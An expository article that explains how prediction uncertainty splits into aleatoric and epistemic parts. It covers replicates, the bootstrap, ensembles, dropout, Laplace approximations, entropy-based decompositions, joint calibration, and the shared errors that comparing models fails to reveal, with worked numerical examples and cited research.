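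If noisy cases are also the unfamiliar ones, correct estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty will rise together, as de Jong and colleagues also prove, so a correlation between the two estimates does not prove that a method has failed. A weakness of their second comparison is that it assumes adding noise leaves the true epistemic uncertainty roughly unchanged. In the laboratory example, doubling the noise also doubles the width of the confidence interval for the average, so a correct epistemic estimate would have to rise.

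### Repeated measurements

We can learn more from two flips of the unknown coin than from one because both depend on the same bias, while chance affects each flip separately. Similarly, repeated measurements at the same input have the same true average but different noise, so their scatter measures the noise without a model.

NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified* explains how statisticians use repeated measurements to check a model. They estimate the noise from the scatter among the repeats, which they call "pure error", and compare it with the noise that the fitted model implies. Without repeats, they have no baseline for this comparison. If the model's figure is clearly larger, the model is probably missing something. Statisticians call the distance between the repeats' average and the model's prediction "lack of fit".

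Penn State's *Decomposing The Error When There Are Replicates* works through an invented example in which a straight line predicts how many new accounts a bank opens from the minimum deposit it requires. At a deposit of $75, the two observations are 28 and 42 accounts, which average 35, while the line predicts 87.5. Each observation is 7 from the average (pure error), and the average is 52.5 from the line (lack of fit). Over all 11 observations, the squared errors add up to 14,742, of which 13,594 come from lack of fit and 1,148 from pure error. In a second example, where a line fits the data well, pure error accounts for 38.5 of the total of 45.1.

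To judge whether lack of fit could be due to chance, statisticians divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind it. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* reports 3,398 for lack of fit and 230 for pure error. If a straight line were the right model, both would estimate σ² and their ratio would be close to 1. The ratio is 14.8, and chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 0.6% of the time.

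The ordinary prediction interval for this line uses s = 40.5 accounts, calculated from the total squared error. The noise estimated from the repeated measurements is only about 15.2 accounts. Most of the interval's width therefore comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, and fitting a curve instead would remove that part of the width.

Repeats are easiest to get from a computer simulation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes a study that ran a simulator five times at each of 200 settings, enough to bring the average standard error of the mean below 2%. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) used data with 100 simulations per input for a stricter test of noise estimates. However, every repeat uses a run that could have explored a new input. Two measurements per input can be enough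 if there are many inputs, since half the squared difference between the two measurements equals σ² on average. Some machine-learning methods train on such pairs.

A hospital can't admit the same patient twice under identical conditions, and the more inputs a model uses, the fewer exact repeats its data will contain. Researchers sometimes ask several people to label the same picture instead. De Jong and colleagues caution that disagreement among the labellers may not be pure noise. Ten people may disagree about the emotion on a face because the expression is ambiguous, or because the signs are there but hard to spot.

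### Resampling and collecting more data

Without repeats, a laboratory can estimate the epistemic part with the bootstrap. It randomly draws a new sample of the same size from its own readings, allowing a reading to be drawn more than once, and computes the average. It does this thousands of times and measures how much the averages vary. *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) describes the spread of such results as a direct estimate of the uncertainty due to a finite sample.

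Resampling can distinguish the two laboratories with the same prediction interval, because the resampled averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the laboratory with four readings and 0.18 for the one with 100. The formula s/√n gives 0.50 and 0.18, so resampling understates the uncertainty in the average when there are very few readings. It also can't show that a model has the wrong shape, because refitting a straight line to resampled data always gives another straight line.

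The most direct way to tell the two sources apart is to collect more data and see whether the uncertainty falls. Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2024) tried this in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, using an artificial problem with two regions that had no data and two that had added noise. Their model's epistemic estimate was high in all four. They added data wherever the model was uncertain and retrained it. After two rounds, the model was still uncertain only in the noisy regions. In a second test, a simulated robot arm had no noise, but the training data left out a range of angles for one joint. The model wrongly predicted aleatoric uncertainty in that range, and this uncertainty disappeared after four rounds of new data.

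This requires new data where the model is uncertain, which is available from a simulator but not from a hospital with only four patients over ninety. Small increases in data may also be hard to interpret. Going from 50 to 100 readings narrows the prediction interval by only about 2% if s stays the same, but s can easily be 10% too high or too low by chance. If the first four readings happened to fall close together, the interval may even widen as more arrive.

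Uncertainty that remains after more data can come from a wrong model as well as from noise. In the bank example, a straight line would still miss the curve after thousands more observations.

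## Splitting uncertainty by comparing many models

The bootstrap measures epistemic uncertainty by how much refitted averages vary. Similarly, many methods for neural networks produce several models that fit the training data about equally well and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the models' predictions differ. They estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the noise that each model predicts.

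### Average noise and disagreement between means

Suppose five neural networks predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Each outputs a mean and a variance for the noise around that mean.

| Network | Mean (days) | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |

The noise variances average 5, which is the aleatoric estimate. The means average 11 days, and their squared distances from 11 are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 0, which average to an epistemic estimate of 2. The total variance is 5 + 2 = 7, so the standard deviation is about 2.6 days.

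The two parts add up because of a rule that statisticians call the law of total variance. Pick one network at random, with mean μₘ and noise variance σₘ², and draw an outcome y from its prediction. If μ̄ is the average of all the means, the distance of y from μ̄ has two parts:

y − μ̄ = (y − μₘ) + (μₘ − μ̄)

Now square both sides and average over networks and outcomes. The square of the first part averages to the mean of the noise variances, and the square of the second to the variance of the means. Squaring also produces a cross term, 2(y − μₘ)(μₘ − μ̄). It averages to zero, because outcomes drawn from any one network lie on average exactly at that network's mean. Therefore

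total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

If the combined prediction is roughly normal, the 95% prediction interval is 11 ± 5.2 days. If the networks all agreed on 11 and kept their noise estimates, it would be 11 ± 4.4 days. More patient records could therefore narrow the interval by only about 15%, provided the noise estimate is right.

The earlier formula for a laboratory scale, σ² + σ²/n, is a special case. With known noise σ and no prior preference for any value, each model is one plausible value of the true average. These values have a variance of σ²/n, and every model has the same noise variance, σ².

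Five networks give only a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Statisticians estimating a variance from a sample of five would divide the sum of the squared distances by 4 instead of 5, which would raise the estimate from 2 to 2.5. Even with that correction, if the means come from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five of them can easily be from 0.35 to 1.67 times the value that an unlimited number of networks would give.

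The networks in the table also predict different noise variances, from 4 to 6. The recipe averages these variances, so it leaves out uncertainty about σ. That uncertainty caused most of the extra width when the laboratory had only four readings.

The method dates from 2017 and 2018. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) credits Kendall and Gal with formalising the split for computer vision, and Depeweg and colleagues with deriving it from the law of total variance for networks with random hidden inputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed in 2017 that a handful of separately trained networks could serve as the models.

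### How a network learns the size of the noise

Training data contain outcomes but no noise variances, so a network has to infer the variance from its own errors. de Jong and colleagues describe the usual design, a network with two outputs (or "heads"), one for the mean μ(x) and one for the variance σ²(x). Training adjusts both to minimise

½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

averaged over the training examples. Apart from a constant, this is the negative logarithm of the normal density at the observed outcome, so minimising it makes the observed outcomes as likely as possible. The second term penalises errors, but less so where the predicted variance is large. The first term rises with the variance, which stops the network from predicting enormous noise everywhere.

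For a group of similar patients whose squared errors average 4, the loss is 2.00 if the network predicts a variance of 1, 1.19 if it predicts 4, and 1.51 if it predicts 16. The loss is lowest at 4 because the variance that minimizes it is always the group's average squared error.

That average includes every kind of error. If the network's means are systematically wrong for some patients, its variance output will be too large because it includes that error as well as the noise. A network that has memorised its training examples makes tiny errors on them, so it learns a variance that is too small for new patients.

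The loss can also slow learning where the network fits badly, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. The correction to the mean is proportional to the error divided by σ²(x), so an error has only a sixteenth of the effect at a predicted variance of 16 that it has at a variance of 1. Early in training, the network can give a high noise estimate to a region it has not yet learned, and this delays learning there. In 2022, Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the lost weight.

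### Where the models come from

A Gaussian process, the method that keeps a distribution over curves, can include every plausible curve at once. Suppose that before any data arrive the curve's height at each input has a variance of 1, and that the noise variance is 0.25. If r is the correlation between the curve's heights at two inputs, then one observation at the first input reduces the variance at the second to

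1 − r² / (1 + 0.25)

The epistemic variance falls to 0.2 at the observed input, where r is 1. It is 0.8 further along, where r is 0.5, and stays at 1 far away, where r is 0. Adding 0.25 gives the total variance at each place. The calculation is exact, but only for the noise and correlations that the user has assumed. The standard method solves a system with one equation per observation, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation.

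A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Five networks need five times as much computation for training and prediction as one, and five times as much storage. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard. They cite Fort and colleagues, who offer the explanation that training from different starting points leads to quite different solutions, while methods that need less computation mostly explore variations of one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg also mention results that qualify this praise, including a finding that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once each network's probabilities have been calibrated.

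An ensemble has no built-in scale for how much its networks disagree. Some practitioners train every network on the full training set, and others give each a different bootstrap sample, which makes the networks disagree more. The learning rate and batch size also affect disagreement. *JUCAL* points out that people usually choose these settings without considering disagreement, so there is little reason to expect the right amount of it.

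Dropout needs only one trained network. It randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step, which makes the units less dependent on one another. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction too. Each pass through the network then uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different answer, as if it came from a different model. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction takes many passes (de Jong and colleagues use 50). The subnetworks share most of their weights, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The size of the estimate also depends on the fraction of units switched off, which controls how strongly dropout constrains the network during training.

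The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and estimates how far its weights could move before the fit became noticeably worse. The data have determined a combination of weights well if the loss rises steeply when that combination changes, but many values remain plausible if the loss stays nearly flat. The method uses this curvature to construct a normal distribution over the weights. For the laboratory's n readings, the second derivative of the loss with respect to μ is n/σ², and its inverse is σ²/n, the variance that the exact calculation gives.

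A network with a million weights would need a million-by-million table of second derivatives, so engineers simplify the table or apply the method to the last layer only. The last-layer version requires no retraining and adds little computation to each prediction, but it treats everything the earlier layers learned as certain.

The table gives computing requirements as multiples of those for one ordinary network, using figures from Gillis and Trappenberg. It omits Gaussian processes because their requirements depend on the number of observations.

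| Source of models | Training | Prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | Cost |
| Dropout with 50 passes | 1 | 50 | Variations of one solution |
| Laplace, last layer | 1, plus the second derivatives | About 1 | Ignores doubt about earlier layers |

Ensembles designed to use fewer computing resources often lose the disagreement between members that makes ensembles useful. BatchEnsemble, for example, gives all its members one shared set of weights and adjusts it slightly for each. According to the survey, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members behave almost identically, so comparing them reveals little.

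### The entropy split for categories

When the outcome is a category, each model gives a set of probabilities, and the usual measure of their spread is entropy. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the single predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference between them.

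Suppose two models estimate the probability that a scan shows a tumour. One gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 bits and the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53. If both models give 0.5, the average and the total stay the same, but each prediction now has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

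The epistemic part is the amount by which knowing the right model would reduce uncertainty about the scan. It is called mutual information because knowing the truth about the scan would reduce uncertainty about the model by the same amount. If the two models start with equal weight and the scan does show a tumour, Bayesian inference gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The uncertainty about which model is right then falls by 0.53 bits, from 1 to 0.47.

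This second reading explains why researchers use the measure to choose which examples to label next. In 1992, MacKay selected training data by how much they were expected to reveal about a network's parameters. Houlsby and colleagues applied the idea to classification in 2011, and Gal and colleagues brought it into deep learning in 2017. The measure remains the most widely used split for categories, according to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026). Like the variance of the means, it leaves out errors that all the models share, which *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) separates out as a "systematic gap".

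The variance split also works for categories if a tumour counts as 1 and its absence as 0. A model that gives probability p then has a noise variance of p(1 − p). For the two models at 0.9 and 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09, the epistemic part is 0.16, and the total is 0.25. The epistemic share is 64% by variance but 53% by entropy for the same predictions.

Neither figure is correct in general. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the measure should follow from the decision at hand and how errors are penalized. Someone predicting a single number, with the squared error as the penalty, should measure uncertainty by the variance. Someone stating probabilities, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, should use entropy.

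When the outcome is a number, entropy can also detect disagreement that the variance split misses. Imagine a car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. One model predicts that the car will pass one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability, and another predicts that it will drive straight on. Both means are 0, so the variance split gives an epistemic part of zero. But observing the car's path once would show which model was right, so the mutual information is one bit. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends the entropy split for such problems, where outcomes cluster around several separate values.

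### One ceiling for both parts

With two categories, total entropy can't exceed 1 bit. The aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to the total, so the larger one part is, the lower the limit on the other. If the aleatoric part is 0.9 bits, the epistemic part is at most 0.1 bits, and it must be zero if the aleatoric part is 1 bit.

De Jong and colleagues consider this a major limitation and attribute the point to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022). If a photograph shows an object that is both unfamiliar to the models and almost completely hidden, both uncertainties should be high, but the split cannot give high values for both.

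Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner who has no data. This learner is as ignorant as possible, so ideal measures of its epistemic and total uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even though the outcome may be random. They conclude that under ideal measures, the epistemic and aleatoric parts cannot always sum to the total, and that the total minus the epistemic part is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

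The trade-off holds for the models' predictions. The average entropy can reach 1 bit only if every model gives exactly 0.5, in which case the models don't disagree. But the aleatoric part is an estimate made by the same models whose knowledge is in doubt. The unknown coin, whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, shows how this affects the estimate as flips come in.

| Flips | Heads | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
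|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

More data cannot change the coin's true aleatoric uncertainty, because the coin stays the same. But more data does change the estimate of it, which rises from 0.72 towards 1 if the coin turns out to be fair and falls towards 0 if it always lands heads.

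The first row contains a second problem. It represents complete ignorance about the coin, but only 0.28 of the 1 bit is epistemic. The epistemic part would reach 1 bit if we knew that the coin had either two heads or two tails, even though we would then know more about it. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than ignorance.

They also object that the measure depends on where the models' predictions lie, even when the gap between them is the same. Two models that predict probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.03 bits, while two that predict 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.11 bits.

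Their experiments also raise a practical concern that the split can depend on how the models are produced. They trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on increasingly square shapes. They expected mainly aleatoric uncertainty near the boundary between the classes. An ensemble of ten networks roughly matched this expectation, but with a Laplace approximation, most of the uncertainty came out as epistemic.

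### Replacing the measure, or keeping it

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023), from Schweighofer's group at Linz, removes the ceiling by comparing every model with every other model instead of with the average. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities would predict outcomes if another set were true. For the models at 0.9 and 0.1, the epistemic part rises from 0.53 to 1.27 bits while the aleatoric part stays at 0.47, which takes the total above the previous limit of 1 bit.

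The new measure gives 0.72 bits instead of 0.28 for the coin that nobody has flipped. It is infinite for the coin with either two heads or two tails, because each of the two models assigns zero probability to the outcome that the other assigns a probability of one. The measure therefore still ranks conflict above ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a single probability close to zero can dominate the result, and they describe a bounded variant that avoids this but is less sensitive.

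Another option is to split uncertainty using variances for each category. *An Isotropic Approach* adopts this split and presents it as free of the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found. It removes the dependence on location, since models at 0.4 and 0.6 have the same variance as models at 0.8 and 1.0. But conflict still ranks above ignorance, with an epistemic variance of 1/4 for the coin with two heads or two tails and 1/12 for the completely unknown coin. Total variance is also still capped at 1/4 for each category. Both variances can grow freely only when the outcome is a number without limits, like the length of a hospital stay.

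Toure and Stephens defend the dependence on location. If a disease has an average predicted probability of 1%, the variance of the models' predictions can't exceed about 0.01, however much they disagree in relative terms, so a variance measure nearly ignores rare categories. They show that mutual information is approximately a sum over categories, in which each contributes

variance of its probability / (2 × its average probability)

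in natural units (1 natural unit is about 1.44 bits). Dividing by the average probability gives rare categories more weight, and it also makes the measure depend on location. In a test on photographs of the retina, they referred cases to a doctor according to the contributions of the two severe grades of disease. Their summary measure of how often the model passed off severe cases as safe was 34.7% lower than when they used mutual information as a whole.

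Bickford Smith and colleagues accept much of the criticism but interpret the two terms more modestly. They treat the average entropy as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. Before the first flip, the estimate of 0.72 bits is an average over all the coins this one might be. That is a reasonable guess, but it is far too low for a fair coin and far too high for one with two heads. In simulations where they knew the right answer, such guesses were often poor when there was little data.

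Mutual information has still been useful for choosing training examples. Bickford Smith and colleagues found cases in which total entropy predicted the long-run fall in uncertainty better than mutual information did, yet mutual information was better for choosing examples. They explain that it estimates how much we will learn about the model from the next observation, which was 0.53 bits for one answer in the tumour example. Someone who buys labels a few at a time needs this short-term estimate.

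The advantage does not appear everywhere. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, found that mutual information did no better than total entropy at choosing pictures of handwritten digits, and worse at choosing pictures of clothing. They also found that the best measure depends on which model makes the final prediction. If a single network predicts and the others only check it, measuring how far the others are from that network works best. If the average of all the networks predicts, measures built around the average do better.

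Many researchers keep the entropy split for practical reasons. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it because it is common, has a clear foundation and has worked. *JUCAL* argues that the dispute over conflict and ignorance rarely matters in practice. Many networks predict probabilities near 0 or 1 far from the training data, so when an ensemble's members are all certain of different answers, there is usually no real evidence that the outcome is free of noise. The paper suggests treating any value at or above that of the completely unknown coin as high, without reading much into differences above that level.

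### Calibrating the two parts together

An ensemble may overestimate noise while its members disagree too little. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, can't fix both errors because it has only one setting, which moves the averaged probabilities closer together or further apart for noisy and unfamiliar cases alike.

*JUCAL* uses two settings, c₁ and c₂, to adjust the scores that each network converts into probabilities. For two categories, these scores amount to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 2 mean 88%. *JUCAL* divides every network's scores by c₁, which mainly changes the aleatoric part. It also multiplies each network's distance from the ensemble's average score by c₂, which mainly changes the epistemic part.

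The table shows the averaged probability for two ensembles of two networks, first without correction and then with one setting raised from 1 to 2.

| Log-odds of the two networks | No correction | c₁ = 2 | c₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 88% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 and 1 | 84% | 72% | 74% |

Raising c₁ makes both predictions less confident. Raising c₂ makes a prediction less confident only where the networks disagree. An ensemble that is underconfident on familiar cases and overconfident on unfamiliar ones can therefore have a low c₁ and a high c₂.

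*JUCAL* chooses its settings by trying many pairs on held-out examples and keeping the pair with the lowest average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true category. The main experiments used language models that other researchers had already adapted to six text classification tasks, with a full and a reduced training set for each. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, *JUCAL* lowered that average by up to 15% and the size of prediction sets by up to 20%. A prediction set is a list of categories that must include the right one with a stated frequency, which was 99% for most of the tasks.

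An ensemble of five networks with *JUCAL* did better on most datasets than an ensemble of fifty with temperature scaling, using about a tenth of the computation per prediction. Choosing JUCAL's two settings took a few minutes on ordinary processors, whereas adapting the language models had taken 3,800 hours on graphics processors.

The split behaved as it should when the training set grew tenfold. In the ensembles of fifty, the epistemic estimate fell on all six tasks, while the aleatoric estimate usually showed no consistent trend. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than the improvement in the predictions, because the procedure uses the held-out examples to score the total prediction and doesn't directly check whether each part has the right size. *JUCAL* also measures both parts by entropy, so the shared ceiling still applies. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that when total uncertainty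 is at its maximum, raising one part must lower the other.

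## What disagreement between models leaves out

Comparing models can reveal only errors that they don't all share. Suppose the average stay for a group of patients is ten days, but five networks predict 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The predictions are close together, so the epistemic estimate is low, although their average is three days off. The error also distorts the aleatoric estimate, because a network can't separate a mistake in its own prediction from noise in the outcome.

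### How a shared error passes for noise

A network trained with the usual loss learns its average squared error as the noise variance. If f(x) is the true average outcome and μ(x) the network's prediction of it, each error has two parts:

y − μ(x) = noise + (f(x) − μ(x))

Squaring this and averaging over many cases with the input x gives σ²(x) from the noise and the squared gap from the rest. The cross term averages to zero, provided the network has not memorised the noise in its training examples. The learned variance therefore tends towards

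σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) derive this result in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*. They also object that earlier work judged methods for separating the two uncertainties mainly by their predictive accuracy, without comparing the noise estimates with the true noise.

In the hospital example, suppose the noise has a variance of 4. The network that predicts 6 days learns a variance of 4 + 16 = 20, the three that predict 7 learn 13, and the one that predicts 8 learns 8. The average of these variances, 13.4, is the ensemble's aleatoric estimate. The variance of the five means is only 0.4, so the ensemble attributes 97% of the uncertainty to noise. Noise actually accounts for 4 of the expected squared error of 13, and the other 9 comes from the error in the ensemble's average prediction.

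The ensemble's total of 13.8 is nearly right, so a prediction interval based on it would pass a coverage check. But the hospital would wrongly conclude from the split that neither more records nor a better model could help much.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to treat the noise in each training example as another unknown. They estimate all the noise values together, require them to average zero, and remove them from the data. With even noise and plenty of data, this reduces the excess from the average squared gap to the variance of the gap. The whole excess of 9 disappears if every prediction is three days too low, but all of it remains if half the predictions are three days too low and half are three days too high. A network that smooths over a wavy curve makes errors in both directions, so the method would help little.

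### Why flexible networks still share errors

A large enough neural network can approximate almost any pattern. *JUCAL* concludes from this that the mismatch between epistemic uncertainty and disagreement vanishes once the models are flexible enough. *Position*, a paper from Ghent University, accepts the premise but not the conclusion, because a network that could represent the true pattern may still not learn it from limited data. Training also usually includes regularisation, such as stopping early or penalising large weights, which favours smoother patterns. Regularisation makes the trained networks more alike and increases their shared error, so disagreement can fall while the bias grows.

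Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, measured how far trained networks' probabilities were from the true ones. They built an image generator from photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and its formulas give the exact probability of each class for any image it produces. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the epistemic error of a ResNet, a standard image network, fell from 0.160 to 0.026 natural units. For a vision transformer, a more recent design, it fell only from 0.131 to 0.117. Noise contributed 0.012, so most of the transformer's remaining loss was epistemic. The experiment didn't involve ensembles, but several transformers with the same wrong probabilities would not disagree.

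### A hard curve with little noise

*Position* tests ensembles on an artificial problem with inputs between 0 and 1. The true curve is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), and the noise has a standard deviation of x². The curve goes through about seven and a half waves below x = 0.4, where there is almost no noise, then slopes gently above 0.4, where the noise is heavy. A correct split would show mainly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and mainly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

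An ensemble of ten networks estimated the noise on the right better as the training set grew from 50 to 500 points. On the left, it missed the waves, estimated high noise where there was almost none, and gave a low epistemic estimate. More data lowered the epistemic estimate further but did not remove the false noise. The other methods that gave low epistemic estimates made the same mistake.

The paper attributes the missed waves to regularisation, but a shortage of data may be enough to explain them. With 100 training points, only about 18 fall below 0.4, and about three fall below 0.1, where the curve completes six waves. No method could recover the curve from so few points. The low epistemic estimate is harder to justify, because epistemic uncertainty should be high where data are scarce.

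### Five sources of epistemic uncertainty

*Position* distinguishes five reasons, apart from noise, why a prediction can differ from the truth. The table gives an example of each and shows how fully comparing models reveals it.

| Source | Example | Does disagreement reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The model is a straight line and the truth is a curve | No |
| Estimation bias | The network could represent the curve, but training tends to smooth it | No |
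| Data uncertainty | Records of other patients would have produced a different model | Partly, if each model gets resampled data |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random start would have produced a different model | Yes, if each model has its own random start |
| Distributional uncertainty | The new patients differ from those in the records | Not reliably |

"Data uncertainty" here means the uncertainty that arises because the training data are only one of many samples the hospital could have collected. Many other papers use the term for aleatoric uncertainty instead.

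A deep ensemble usually trains every network on the same data, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from which training set was drawn. To measure that uncertainty, the Ghent researchers drew 20 separate training sets from their artificial problem and trained ten networks on each. The variance among the predictions of networks trained on the same set, averaged over the 20 sets, is the procedural part. The variance between the 20 sets' average predictions is the data part. For a real example, they split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of a trip's duration.

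The table compares the sum of the two parts, as the reference, with the epistemic variance that each method reported.

| Method | Artificial, 100 points | Artificial, 500 points | Taxi trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |

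For the taxi trips, the procedural part of the reference is 0.0096 and the data part is 0.0033. The deep ensemble's 0.0083 is close to the procedural part, which supports the paper's explanation. The explanation fits the artificial problem less well. The procedural part was larger than the data part at almost every input there, so with 100 points an ensemble that captured all of it should have given about 0.02 or more, but it gave 0.007.

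Training each network in the bootstrap ensemble on a different resample of the data did not help either. *Position* points out that resampling can only reuse observations already in the data set. The Laplace approximation instead gave too high an estimate on the artificial problem, about a hundred times the reference at 100 points.

The reference measures only variation between trained networks, so it leaves out their shared bias. On the taxi trips, this bias seems to have distorted the noise estimate very little on average. The ensemble's estimate of 0.122 differed by only 0.0004 from one the researchers obtained with the full data set. But the second estimate came from similar networks, which may share the same errors, and the two estimates differed more for trips that the model predicted badly.

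### When training removes the disagreement

Procedural uncertainty depends on how people train the networks and need not match their epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for two opposite situations.

In one case, training leads every network to the same best answer. In the earlier scan example, one model gives a 0.9 probability of a tumour and another gives 0.1. If nothing favours either model, the best single forecast is 50%. Every network in an ensemble trained on many such problems learns to predict 50%. Their disagreement falls to zero, but the epistemic uncertainty from not knowing whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.1 is still 0.53 bits.

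Young checked this with ensembles of eight small networks. In each practice problem, a hidden coin set the probability of the outcome to 0.9 or 0.1, and the network saw only 12 random digits unrelated to the coin. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.3681 natural units (the same 0.53 bits) throughout. The ensemble's estimate was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. If the ensemble had sampled from the posterior, about half its networks would have predicted 0.9 and half 0.1, which gives the right figure.

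The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best answer and that training reaches it. These assumptions suit networks trained on a great many small data sets so that they can make predictions from a new one without retraining, but they do not describe an ordinary deep ensemble, which trains on a single data set.

### When disagreement is left over from the random start

Young's other theorem concerns models with more adjustable weights than observations, so that many settings fit the data perfectly. Consider a model that predicts

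y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

from training data in which x₂ is always 0. Training determines w₁ but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the training errors. Each model in the ensemble therefore keeps the random value of w₂ with which it started. If these starting values have a standard deviation of α, the predictions for a new case with x₂ = 3 have a standard deviation of 3α from this source. An engineer who starts training with weights ten times as large gets ten times the apparent ignorance.

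For any number of weights, with noiseless data and a linear model, the variance of the ensemble's predictions for an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data, and ‖Px‖ is its length. If the true weights come from a prior with standard deviation τ, the correct epistemic variance is τ²‖Px‖². The ensemble's estimate is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be as large or as small as one likes.

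Young tested the formula on models with 60 weights and 20 observations, using 256 models in each ensemble and values of α from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance typically differed from the formula's value by 1.9%. With τ at 1, the ensemble's estimate ranged from about a thousandth of the true value to a hundred times it. The estimate was right only where α equaled τ.

The factor ‖Px‖² is the same in both formulas, however, so under this prior the ensemble still correctly ranks inputs by how little information the data provide about them. That may be enough for choosing the next training example, but a hospital can't use the ranking to determine how many days wide an interval should be. Young notes an earlier finding that ensembles do sample from the posterior if their starting weights come from the prior and training keeps them anchored to it. This requires a trustworthy prior, which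 is hard to find for a large network.

Ordinary ensembles lie somewhere between the two situations, because engineers stop training early and choose the starting scale for other reasons.

### Larger networks disagree less

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that larger networks disagreed less, even though a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. They varied network width and the number of training images, and measured the epistemic estimate with ensembles of ten and with dropout. On handwritten digits, the estimate fell with more data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks grew. On small colour photographs, it was low for large networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak. They call this region the "hole".

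The hole affects a common use of these estimates, recognising images unlike any in the training data. When large networks were trained on little data, their epistemic estimates were lower on average for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so using the estimates to tell the two apart worked worse than guessing. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, and the researchers had not found out why.

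Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves internally like an ensemble. Comparing averages of many networks reveals little disagreement, because averaging removes most of it. Kirsch showed this effect by dividing 24 image networks into groups and comparing the groups' averages. As the groups got larger, the epistemic estimate for unfamiliar images fell and became worse at separating them from familiar ones.

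Kirsch looked for hidden variety inside a single wide network by searching for ten sub-networks that used different weights but still fitted the training data. These sub-networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. This result fits the hypothesis but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove it. The search also deliberately favoured sub-networks that differed.

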